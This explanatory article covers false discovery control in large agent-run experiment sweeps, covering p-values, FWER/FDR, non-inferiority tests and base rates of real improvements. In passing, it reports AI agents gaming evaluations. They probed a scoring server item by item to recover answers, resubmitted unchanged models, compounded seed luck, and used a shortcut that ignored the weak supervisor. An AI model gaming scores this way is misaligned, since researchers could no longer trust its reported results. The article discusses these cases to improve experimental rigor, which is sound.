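# Controlling false discoveries in large automated experiment sweeps

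## How automated sweeps produce false improvements

An automated experiment sweep is a large set of experiments in which software agents do most of the scoring of many candidates on the same metric. In AI safety research, a candidate is a proposed intervention, such as a training method, a data mix or a prompt. The metric is often a failure rate, such as how often a model lies, leaks private information or follows a harmful instruction on a fixed set of test items. The agents compare each candidate with a baseline, which is the model or method without the change, and the team keeps the candidates that score best.

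Part of every score is luck. A test set is only a sample of the situations a model might meet, so a candidate with no real effect will score slightly above the baseline on some samples and slightly below it on others. This is a minor problem with one candidate, but among thousands, some worthless ones will have large gains by luck, and a team that keeps the best scores will keep many of them. Statisticians call this problem multiple comparisons or multiple testing, and have had methods for it since the early 1950s. Four decades later, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) wrote in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* that these methods were still not in wide use, and gave medical research as an example. AI agents have made it easy to run into the same problem on a much larger scale.

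### Two sweeps from 2026

Two studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrate that scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker model. This task stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

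Each of the nine agents had its own isolated workspace, and all of them shared a forum and a code store. They could submit predictions to a remote server for scoring an unlimited number of times. After five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours, the best score was 0.97. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents' work cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited scoring essentially turned their test set into a validation set, which guides development and so can't provide an independent test of the result.

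The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), was broader. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violation and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier literature and a shared leaderboard, wrote up one method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and sent the model to a separate evaluator, which returned scores on three to five benchmarks. The result went on the leaderboard, and the agent started again.

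The agents proposed 1,601 methods by the paper's pooled count, though its charted counts for the separate failures add up to 1,660. They proposed between 151 and 221 methods for each of nine failures, and 44 for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). The benchmarks averaged about 200 test items each. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so there is little financial reason to stop at 1,601 methods.

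Chen and colleagues say that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is "biased upwards", but their results are not mostly noise. The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score, and the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Luck does not close 82% of the gap, as the winning method for deception did. It becomes a serious alternative explanation when the true gains are only a few percentage points, about the size of the noise in the score.

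### What a single test establishes

A benchmark's items are a sample from a wider population of situations. A candidate truly improves the metric if it would lower the failure rate over that whole population, regardless of its result on the sample. A null candidate is one that does not truly improve the metric, and the null hypothesis is the assumption that the candidate being tested is null.

The p-value is the probability that a null candidate would produce a result at least as favourable as the one observed. The team accepts the candidate (in statistical terms, rejects the null hypothesis) if the p-value is at or below the significance level, a cut-off chosen in advance, conventionally 0.05. A one-sided test, the natural choice here, counts only results in the favourable direction as evidence. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real improvement of a given size.

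People very often read a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the candidate is null. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this first among 25 misinterpretations. The calculation assumes that the candidate is null, so its result cannot be the probability that the candidate is null. To calculate that probability, a team also needs the base rate, the share of proposed candidates that truly improve the metric, which the test does not provide.

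Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value is valid only if nobody chose to report the result because its p-value was small. Choosing results that way can produce small p-values even when the null hypothesis is correct. This matters more for sweeps than for most research, because a sweep that reports its best candidates selects them that way by design.

### A sweep of 2,000 candidates

Suppose a sweep tries 2,000 candidates. Of these, 100 are real improvements, and each cuts the failure rate by 4 percentage points. The other 1,900 have no effect, so the base rate of real improvements is 5%. The agents run every candidate and the baseline on the same 1,000 test items, and each candidate's pass/fail result differs from the baseline's on 20% of the items.

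Each item scores +1 if the candidate passes and the baseline fails, −1 if the reverse happens, and 0 if they agree. The measured gain is the average score across the 1,000 items. On average, a null candidate passes 100 of the 200 items on which the two disagree and fails the other 100, for a gain of zero. A candidate that is truly 4 points better passes about 120 and fails about 80, a difference of 40 items in 1,000, or 4 points.

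The standard error, the typical distance between the measured gain and the true one, follows from the variance of a single item. For a null candidate the values average zero, and their squares average 0.20, because one item in five contributes a 1 and the rest contribute nothing. The variance is therefore 0.20. (For a real candidate it is 0.20 minus the square of 0.04, or 0.1984, which makes no practical difference.) If the items are independent draws, the standard error of the average is

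√(0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0141, or about 1.4 percentage points.

A true gain of 4 points is just under three standard errors. At a one-sided level of 0.05, the cut-off is 1.645 standard errors above zero, or a measured gain of about 2.3 points. Each of the 1,900 null candidates has a 5% chance of clearing it, so on average 95 will. The measured gains of real candidates centre on 4 points, about 1.2 standard errors above the cut-off, so about 88% of real candidates clear it, and this percentage is the power of the test.

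| | Accepted | Not accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real candidates | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Null candidates | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 183 | 1,817 | 2,000 |

On average, the team should expect to accept 183 candidates, of which 95, or 52%, do nothing, though any one sweep would differ somewhat. The test worked as designed. It accepted one null candidate in twenty, as its significance level allows, and found most of the real improvements. But null candidates outnumber real ones by 19 to 1, so the few null candidates that pass still outnumber the real improvements that pass. Only 48% of the accepted candidates are real, so it would be wrong to read "p below 0.05" as "95% likely to be real".

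### Error rates for a whole sweep

A significance level limits the false positive rate of a single test. To limit false positives across a sweep, a team first has to define the family, the full set of tests that the limit covers, and then choose which measure of error to control. Benjamini and Hochberg define the main options using the number of candidates the team accepts and the number of those that are null.

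The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of accepting at least one null candidate in the family. It rises quickly with the number of null candidates. If the tests were independent, testing 20 null candidates at the 0.05 level would give a 64% chance of at least one false acceptance, testing 100 would give more than 99%, and testing 1,900 would make one practically certain.

The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of accepted candidates in one sweep that are null, and it counts as zero if the team accepts nothing. In the example it is about 52%. This is probably the number a team most wants to know, but the team can't observe it because nobody can see which of the 183 accepted candidates are null. No procedure can guarantee a low FDP in every sweep either. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that if every candidate in the family is null, a single acceptance makes the FDP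 100%.

They proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, which is the average false discovery proportion over imagined repetitions of the entire sweep. If a procedure holds the FDR at 10%, the share of null candidates among those accepted will average no more than 10%, though it can be higher in any one sweep.

### Where the false improvements come from

The running example isolates the simplest cause of false improvements, the number of tests. All 95 false acceptances would occur even if every candidate had a new test set and the agents behaved perfectly. A team can correct for the number of tests only if it knows that number, and automated research makes it easy to lose count. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that a typical pipeline keeps no record of the comparisons an agent silently discards. It argues that an agent is p-hacking if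 it tries many tests, metrics or random seeds and reports the one that clears the threshold, "whether or not it represents the act to itself". If the team in the example saw only its 183 accepted candidates, and not the other 1,817, it could not judge how many of the 183 were likely to be false.

Choosing the top scorer causes a different error, which affects real improvements as well as null candidates. The top candidate usually got there through a mix of merit and luck, so its measured gain tends to exceed its true gain, an effect called the winner's curse. If the errors of the 1,900 null candidates were independent, the luckiest of them would on average show a gain of about 4.8 points, more than the true gain of any candidate in the sweep.

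Smaller test sets make this worse. With 200 items (the average size in the August study) and the same 20% disagreement, the standard error rises to 3.2 points, and the luckiest of 150 null methods would appear to gain about 8 points on a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues' combined score gave some protection because it fell to zero unless a method beat the baseline on every benchmark, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Even so, some of their agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score.

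The hardest error to correct arises when agents learn from the scores. In both Anthropic studies, the agents saw earlier results before proposing the next method, so the test set, including its random quirks, partly shaped their later candidates. Scoring new candidates on data that helped shape them is called adaptive reuse. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates the same three causes and notes that the number of tests and the selection of the best result would produce false improvements even if every round used fresh data. Adaptation produces them only because the data are reused. Standard corrections do not cover adaptive reuse because they assume that each candidate was chosen independently of the data used to test it.

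Wen and colleagues saw extreme cases of agents exploiting evaluation scores. One agent trained models from many random seeds, used the best-scoring one to train the next generation of models, and repeated the cycle, so that each round built on the luck of the last. Agents also worked out correct answers from the scoring server by changing the prediction on one test item, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. An agent can produce false improvements without deliberately exploiting the scores, because reading a leaderboard and doing more of what worked draws on the same information, only more slowly.

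Sun and colleagues measured the combined effect of all three causes in an automated loop. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a machine-learning pipeline for 200 rounds, and the loop tested them on one fixed evaluation set. The researchers then checked each promoted change against 50,000 examples that the loop had never used. Under the worst of the promotion rules they compared, 20.7% of promotions were false. The task was classifying types of forest cover, so this figure can't be used to estimate the rate in safety research, but it shows that the problem occurs in a working loop as well as in theory.

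All three errors concern the gap between a candidate's score and its true effect on the metric. A metric can also measure the wrong thing, because the proxy (the safety metric that a team measures) can differ from the target (the safety property that it wants). In the April study, one agent working on mathematics problems found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It then ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the work. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. The gain on the metric was real, and shortcuts of this kind kept working on test data from a different distribution. A larger test set would only have made the p-value smaller, even though the method had nothing to do with learning from a weaker supervisor.

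## Choosing which error rate to limit

How many false acceptances a team can tolerate depends on what it will do with the accepted candidates. In the running example, 95 of the 183 accepted candidates are useless, which may be acceptable for a list of leads to test again but not for a set of safeguards. Rosenblatt's *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) points out that statisticians have written much more about procedures for controlling error rates than about how to choose which rate to control.

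### Six error rates

Let m be the number of tests in the family, R the number of candidates the team accepts, V the number of accepted candidates that are null, and W the number of accepted candidates that truly make the metric worse. The team can see R but not V or W. E is the average over imagined repetitions of the sweep, and P is a probability. The last column applies each definition to the running example at the 0.05 level, assuming independent tests.

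| Error rate | Definition | Running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-test rate | E(V) / m | 4.75% |
| Family-wise error rate (FWER) | P(V ≥ 1) | over 99.9% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | E(FDP), where FDP = V / R, or 0 if R = 0 | about 52% |
| Marginal FDR | E(V) / E(R) | about 52% |
| False discovery exceedance | P(FDP > γ), for a chosen bound γ | about 73% for γ = 50% |
| Wrong-sign rate | E(W / R), or 0 if R = 0 | 0% |

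The per-test rate looks reassuring because its denominator includes everything the agents tried. Rosenblatt notes that a researcher can lower this rate by adding "junk" hypotheses, such as the air around the head in a brain scan. If the agents in the example tried another 2,000 null candidates, the per-test rate would stay near 5%, but null candidates would make up 69% of the accepted list.

Adding candidates that obviously work can lower the FDR too. In an automated sweep, this can happen without intent to cheat. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of their agents' methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. If a list contains 50 close variants of one good method and five unrelated null candidates, its FDP is below 10%, even though only one of its six distinct ideas works.

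The marginal FDR is easier to handle mathematically than the FDR, and the two are close when a family has many independent tests. They differ most when acceptances are rare. If every candidate is null, the marginal FDR is 100% for any procedure that ever accepts a candidate, while the FDR equals the FWER and can be low.

Because the FDR is an average, a 10% limit would permit a procedure that accepted only real improvements in nine of every ten sweeps and only null candidates in the other. A limit on the exceedance rules this out, for example by requiring that the FDP exceed 20% in at most 5% of sweeps.

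The wrong-sign rate counts only harmful candidates, while the other rates count useless and harmful candidates as the same mistake. It is zero in the running example because no candidate there is harmful. A candidate that truly raised the failure rate by 1 point would still clear the 2.3-point cut-off about 0.9% of the time, compared with 5% for a candidate with no effect.

### Three decisions

Suppose that accepting a null candidate costs F, that missing a real improvement costs M, and that a particular candidate has probability q of being null. Accepting it has an expected cost of q × F, and leaving it out has an expected cost of (1 − q) × M. The team should accept it if

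q < M / (F + M).

If a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a miss, the team should accept only candidates with less than a 5% chance of being null. If a miss is four times as bad as a false acceptance, it should accept any candidate with less than an 80% chance of being null. Calculating this chance requires the base rate. *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* (Greenland and Hofman, 2019) argues that every statistical method that produces a decision has assumptions built into it about how bad each error is, whether or not anyone states them.

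A team that will deploy one winner as a safeguard needs a strict limit on the FWER, perhaps 5% or 1%. If the winner is null, the team relies on protection that doesn't exist and may relax other precautions. Missing a real improvement matters less, because the example contains 100 of them and the team needs only one. If a procedure never accepts more than one candidate, its FDR equals its FWER, because the FDP can only be 0 or 1.

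Choosing the safeguard to deploy from a longer list with a looser guarantee is a mistake. In the running example, a cut-off that held the FDR at 10% would accept about 60 candidates, of which about six would be null. Retesting all 60 would waste about six tests, but if the team deployed whichever one was cheapest to run, it would have about a one in ten chance of deploying a safeguard that does nothing.

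Even that 10% applies only if the choice doesn't depend on the test results. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proves that an FDR limit also holds for a subset of the accepted list if the user selects the subset independently of the p-values. Otherwise there is no guarantee, because the risk of a false discovery varies along the list. In the example, a candidate that barely cleared the cut-off would have about a 30% chance of being null, while the top scorer would almost certainly be real. The top scorer is a safe choice here only because every real candidate has a fairly large effect.

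False discoveries have different consequences for a team that stacks many small changes into one model. Suppose the team accepts 50 changes, 45 of which each cut the failure rate by 0.2 points, and the effects add up to a gain of 9 points. If the other five do nothing, they only add compute and complexity. If each of them raises the failure rate by 0.2 points, the gain falls to 8 points. A looser cut-off that let in 20 more real changes and 20 that do nothing would raise the gain from 9 points to 13, even though the FDP would rise from 10% to 28%.

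A fairly generous FDR limit is reasonable for a stack if the team also limits the wrong-sign rate. If useless changes would be hard to remove later, limiting the exceedance is better than limiting the FDR, because the team builds the stack only once and doesn't benefit from a good average over hypothetical repetitions. Changes can also interfere with each other, so the combined model needs its own comparison with the baseline.

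With a shortlist, a false acceptance leads to one more test, while a missed improvement may never be looked at again. An FDR of 10% is harmless here and may be too strict. Returning from the list of 60 to the uncorrected list of 183 would add 123 candidates, 34 of them real. If each retest took half an hour of training, as the methods in the August study did, the team would use about 60 GPU-hours to find 34 more improvements.

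Rosenblatt describes a medical case where misses matter even more. A surgeon about to remove a brain tumour needs a scan to show which regions handle speech, and overlooking one could leave the patient unable to talk. None of the six rates measures misses. Rosenblatt suggests the false non-discovery rate, the expected share of rejected candidates that are real. In a sweep with few real candidates, this rate is always small (about 2% for the list of 60), so the share of real improvements missed is more informative. That share is 12% for the list of 183 and 46% for the list of 60.

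The choice of family also changes what a limit means. In a study like Chen and colleagues', a team could set a 10% FDR for each of the ten alignment failures or for all ten together. Rosenblatt quotes an approximation by the statistician Daniel Yekutieli, derived for some cases, for the overall FDR when each family has its own limit α:

α × (total acceptances + number of families) / (total acceptances + 1).

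With ten families and a 10% limit in each, the overall rate is about 11% if there are 100 acceptances in total, but 25% if there are only five. Separate limits are therefore reasonable when most families produce many acceptances, and risky when most produce none.

### The argument for no correction

Some researchers reject corrections altogether. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued that a correction reduces false positives only by increasing missed findings. Rothman also argued that routine corrections assume a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for anything researchers observe. In Rothman's view, empirical research instead assumes that nature follows regular laws, so scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

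In *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*, Rubin (2021) made the related argument that a researcher who tests many hypotheses and makes a separate claim about each doesn't need to correct for the number of tests.

In a 2022 review of Rubin's paper, Goeman replies that this misunderstands the FWER, which applies under any mix of true and false null hypotheses, not only when all of them are true. Goeman's example is a study that tests whether each of 20 colours of jelly bean causes acne. Without a correction, the chance of at least one false claim falls only from 64% to 60% if two of the colours do cause acne. Likewise, the 100 real improvements in the running example don't reduce the risk of false discoveries among the other 1,900 candidates. Goeman adds that Rubin's rule would let a researcher claim without correction that teal jelly beans cause acne, but not that at least one colour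 does, although the second claim follows from the first.

Greenland and Hofman call the no-correction position "wildly impractical in large-scale searches", where people can't judge by intuition how many findings are due to chance. But they are just as critical of the Bonferroni correction, which limits the FWER by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. They think it makes sense only when real effects are very rare and false positives are so much worse than misses that a few percent power for each test is acceptable.

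Rothman's argument is strongest for a shortlist, where following a false lead takes little effort. It is much weaker for deployment, where the candidate may never be tested again. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, observe that fields with few leads tend not to correct for multiple testing, while fields with very many leads have to. Automated sweeps resemble the second group because they produce very many leads.

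Pawitan and Sjölander also describe a loophole in multiple-testing corrections. In a cancer drug study that compared ten patient characteristics, the smallest p-value was 0.007, which a Bonferroni correction raises to 0.07. If the researchers gave that one variable to another group, the second group could run a single test on the same data and call the result significant without a correction. A sweep has the same loophole if each agent counts only its own tests. Clinical researchers close it by naming the main hypothesis in advance, and a team running a sweep can similarly write down which tests belong to the family before the agents start.

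### Requirements on several metrics

Safety teams often want a candidate to improve on several benchmarks. Suppose a team tests a candidate on four benchmarks, each at the 0.05 level, and accepts it only if it passes all four tests. The null hypothesis is that the candidate fails to improve on at least one benchmark. If that is true, the candidate will be accepted only if it passes the test on a benchmark where it has no real gain, which happens at most 5% of the time. The error rate for that candidate is therefore at most 5% with no correction across benchmarks, even if their results are correlated.

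Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is the union of the four separate ones, and acceptance requires passing all four tests (the intersection). Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives the example of a researcher who shows that two averages are nearly equal by using two tests, neither of which needs a correction, to rule out a large difference in each direction.

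Requiring a candidate to pass all four tests reduces power. If a real candidate has an 88% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, its chance of passing all four is only 60%. The team still has to correct for the number of candidates, because a candidate that greatly improves three benchmarks and does nothing on the fourth passes about 5% of the time, and a large sweep may contain many of those.

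Accepting a candidate that improves on any one of the four benchmarks needs a correction. If the tests are independent and each uses a threshold of 0.05, a candidate with no effect on any benchmark has an 18.5% chance of passing at least one. Testing each benchmark at 0.0125 keeps that chance at or below 5%.

Chen and colleagues' combined score resembles an intersection-union test but is weaker, because it requires only a measured gain on every benchmark, not a statistically significant one. A method with no effect has roughly a 50% chance of a measured gain on each benchmark, so its chance of a positive combined score is about 1 in 8 with three independent benchmarks and 1 in 32 with five. A method that greatly improved results on all but one benchmark, and had no effect on that one, would get a positive score about half the time.

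If a team doesn't need improvement on every metric, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends choosing one primary metric before the experiment and reporting a few secondary metrics regardless of their results. Only the primary metric can then justify acceptance, which avoids the extra false positives that come from accepting a result when any one of four metrics improves.

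### Checks for harm

An intervention that reduces deception may also make a model worse at other things. The usual safeguard is to test for a loss of capability and accept the candidate if the test finds none. Passing this test does not show that the model kept its capabilities, because when a test does not reject its null hypothesis, as Hemerik puts it, "we simply do not make a claim at all". If the test set is small, the test can miss even a serious loss.

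The August study shows how much harm a capability gate can miss. The gate used 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions. It disqualified a method only if the method's 95% confidence interval on one of these benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

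MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten reported methods. IFEval scores fell for all ten, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but all ten methods still passed the gate. Chen and colleagues calculate that the gate could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points, and they acknowledge that passing it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

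The gate was lenient partly because it checked whether two separate intervals overlapped. With 200 prompts and a pass rate of about 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points on either side of the score, so the intervals overlap unless the scores are nearly 13 points apart. A standard two-sided test of the difference between independent samples would detect a drop of about 9 points.

All ten methods' instruction-following scores fell. If none of the methods had any true effect and their results were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000. The runs weren't fully independent, because they used the same 200 prompts and some started from the same model, but the result is still hard to attribute to chance. The true drops may be somewhat larger than the measured ones, since the gate had already removed the methods with the worst scores.

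A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team first states a margin Δ, the largest loss it will tolerate. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is worse than the baseline by Δ or more, and the candidate passes only if the data reject it. With paired results on the same prompts, the test statistic is

T = (average change + Δ) / standard error,

and at a one-sided 0.05 level the candidate passes if T is at least about 1.645. Equivalently, the lower confidence bound on the change must be above −Δ.

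With 200 prompts and 20% disagreement, the standard error is again about 3.2 points. A candidate with a measured drop of 9.5 points would have a lower bound of about −15 points, so it would fail for any margin smaller than 15 points. But a harmless candidate would also usually fail with a 2-point margin, passing only about 16% of the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take about 3,100 prompts with that margin, or about 500 with a 5-point margin.

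A smaller test set makes the August gate easier to pass but a non-inferiority test harder to pass, so the non-inferiority test gives a team the right incentive. The intersection-union argument also applies here, so a team can require improvement on the safety metric and non-inferiority on all three capability benchmarks, testing each at 0.05 without correcting across the four. Correcting a gate that tests for harm would widen the confidence intervals and let even larger losses through.

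## How often proposed changes really work

In the running example, 52% of the accepted candidates are null. That figure depends as much on the assumption that 5% of the candidates are real as it does on the test. A team with better ideas could use the same test and cut-off, and a much smaller share of its accepted candidates would be null.

### From base rate to false share

Let b be the base rate, α the significance level and N the number of candidates. The sweep then contains b × N real candidates and (1 − b) × N null ones. On average the team accepts a share α of the null candidates, and a share of the real ones equal to the power of the test. Dividing the null acceptances by all acceptances gives the expected false share:

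(1 − b)α / [(1 − b)α + b × power].

The number of candidates, N, cancels out, so a sweep of 20,000 has the same expected false share as a sweep of 200 if the proposals are equally good. The table applies the formula to candidates with a true gain of 4 points and the example's 20% disagreement with the baseline.

| Base rate | 1,000 items, α = 0.05 (power 88%) | 200 items, α = 0.05 (power 35%) | 1,000 items, α = 0.001 (power 40%) |
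| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 18% | 36% | 1% |
| 10% | 34% | 56% | 2% |
| 5% | 52% | 73% | 5% |
| 1% | 85% | 93% | 20% |

With 1,000 items and α at 0.05, the accepted list contains more null candidates than real ones whenever the base rate is below about 5.4%. That comparison averages over the whole list, but a candidate that barely clears the 2.3-point cut-off is more likely to be null than the average accepted candidate. At a base rate of 5%, its chance of being null is about 91%.

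*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) applies the formula to a test publicised by a marketing website. A new landing page had apparently raised sales conversions by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. The old page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors, and the new one had 12 from 75. A test that small had about a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, which is already large for a single change to a website. Even if a third of all such changes worked, a significant result from a test with 3% power would be false 63% of the time.

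Analytics Toolkit's *False Positive Risk in A/B Testing* rejects this use of the formula. It argues that the equation does not work, that published estimates are therefore inaccurate, and that the result adds no information about a particular test beyond its p-value. The last point is fair, since the same 52% applies to every accepted candidate in the example, strong or weak. But a team judging a whole list wants the average, which the formula gives by simple counting. The main difficulty is that teams rarely know the base rate or the power.

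### Online product experiments

The longest records come from companies that run A/B tests, which show a website change to a random subset of users. Kohavi and colleagues collected published success rates of 33% at Microsoft as a whole, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. Success meant a true improvement in the company's main metric, and each organisation judged its own experiments. Kohavi and colleagues warn that companies count successes differently and that nobody knows the true rates. They calculate false shares from 6% at Microsoft to 26% at Airbnb, assuming 80% power and a one-sided level of 0.025. At the running example's level of 0.05, Airbnb's figure would be about 42%.

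In a 2024 paper, Kohavi and Chen put the most common success rates at 10% to 20%. They distinguish the true success rate from the "win" rate, the share of experiments that show a statistically significant improvement. Microsoft's 33% appears to be a win rate. In slides from 2016, Kohavi and Dmitriev reported that a third of the company's ideas had a significant positive effect, a third no significant effect and a third a significant negative effect. If safety interventions have similar results, the running example is too optimistic in assuming that every failed candidate is harmless.

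*False Discovery in A/B Testing* used three statistical methods to estimate how many effects were truly zero, without judging individual experiments. It estimated that about 70% of 4,964 effects, from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform, were zero. The other 30% include harmful changes as well as improvements, so the success rate was lower than 30%. The study also estimated that between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the two-sided 5% level were false.

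Published successes can also do worse when retested. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, ran eight large tests of four popular design patterns, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight estimated effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Two were significant in the expected direction, one was significant in the opposite direction, and five were inconclusive. Even these tests were too small to measure effects on revenue, so they measured substitutes such as click-through rate. They had 80% power to detect effects of 0.3% to 2.2%, depending on the test, so the inconclusive results don't rule out smaller benefits.

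### Re-tests of machine-learning methods

Researchers have published many modifications to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase at Google and compared each with the same baseline on pre-training loss, three fine-tuning tasks and English–German translation. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that did tended to be minor changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes first developed in that codebase.

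A method can fail such a re-test because the testers implemented it incorrectly. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. The researchers also kept the training settings fixed, which puts any method that needs different settings at a disadvantage.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent repeated this kind of test in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, using 19 mostly newer changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters. A change succeeded if it raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by more than random variation between training runs could explain. Six changes passed at the usual 0.05 significance level, but only two did after a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, which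 leaves one success in 19, or 5%.

The same data can give very different counts of successful changes, depending on the test. Zhao and colleagues estimated the random variation from only three baseline runs, so the corrected p-values are less reliable than they look. Softpick, the surviving change, had a p-value of 0.0053 when its three runs were compared directly with the three baseline runs. Multiplying that by 19 to correct for the number of changes tested gives 0.10, so none of the 19 passed this stricter test.

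On the other hand, seven changes that had looked promising at the smaller size completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline. Their gains were at least 0.9 percentage points, more than four times the standard deviation between baseline runs at the smaller size. Two of the seven had not been significant at that size even without a correction. All seven comparisons used the same single baseline run. An unusually poor run would have inflated all seven gains, but one poor enough to explain them entirely would be very unlikely. Depending on the rule used to judge success, between none and seven of the 19 changes worked, a success rate of 0% to 37%.

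Several optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training, had been reported to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care and measured how much training data each needed to reach a given loss. Much of the reported advantage came from comparisons with poorly tuned versions of AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

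A speed-up of 1.1 times is still a real improvement. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found that two of the rival optimizers consistently outperformed AdamW on models with several billion parameters, after modifying one of them, SOAP, to make it stable. Whether the new optimizers count as successes depends on how large a gain someone needs. A base rate therefore has to come with a minimum effect size, since the rate will be lower for a team that cares only about gains of 4 points than for a team that would welcome half a point.

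### Searches run by agents

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and tests each edit. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or 3%. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List) reports 29 kept changes from 276 experiments, or 11%.

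In both counts, success meant a better score on the loop's own metric, with no independent check, so some of the kept changes may be false promotions. Together, the 20 improvements made a larger model about 11% faster to train. That is good evidence that the set was useful, but a few of the 20 could account for the whole speedup.

Later studies of such loops mostly report the total gain, which also doesn't show how many of the changes worked. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) ran 1,197 trials and improved three training recipes by 0.81%, 4.59% and 38.7%. Each of those gains could have come from a few large successes or many small ones.

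*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more careful count. The system it describes, also called CodeScientist and built at the Allen Institute for AI, generated about 2,000 research ideas about language-model agents in virtual environments. An expert picked 50, and the system attempted each five times, for 250 experiments. Only 41% of the experiments ran to completion. The system flagged 19 of the 50 ideas as having interesting results.

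Three outside researchers then read the papers the system had written about those 19. For 13 of the papers, at least two of the three judged the work minimally sound and novel. One of the study's authors checked the code, reran experiments with more samples, and rejected seven of the 13. Three of the seven reported that a new agent beat a standard one, but the advantage disappeared in the larger samples. In another of the seven, the agent built a graph, never used it, and chose its actions at random.

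Six discoveries were left, which is 32% of those flagged and 12% of the ideas tested. The 12% overstates the base rate for the system's proposals, because the expert had already chosen the most promising ideas. In a pilot without human input, 2 of 100 ideas passed an internal review. Most of the six discoveries were about what language models do badly. Only two were methods that beat an alternative, which is the closest equivalent to a successful candidate in a sweep.

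### Why the rates are hard to transfer

These figures range from about 2% to 33%. With the running example's test, the lowest rate gives a false share of 74% and the highest gives 10%, so using a rate from the wrong field could change a team's decision.

The success rates differ partly because the studies tested different kinds of change. Many of Karpathy's 700 experiments adjusted existing code, while some of CodeScientist's ideas required a new agent or benchmark. Small adjustments are less likely to break something, but their benefits are usually small too, and a test designed to detect 4-point gains would miss most of those benefits.

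The source of the ideas also matters. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round of autoresearch had cut one training time from 1.8 hours to 1.65 after the agent was told to look for ideas in a related project. *Rehearse* (2026) tested this more systematically on the same kind of loop, with five runs of 100 experiments for each set-up. Agents that proposed one idea at a time improved the model by 7.1% on average. Those that proposed several and ran the first improved it by 6.9%, and those that ran the one they predicted would work best improved it by 8.4%. The base rate among tested candidates therefore depends on how a team filters proposals, even if the same model generates them.

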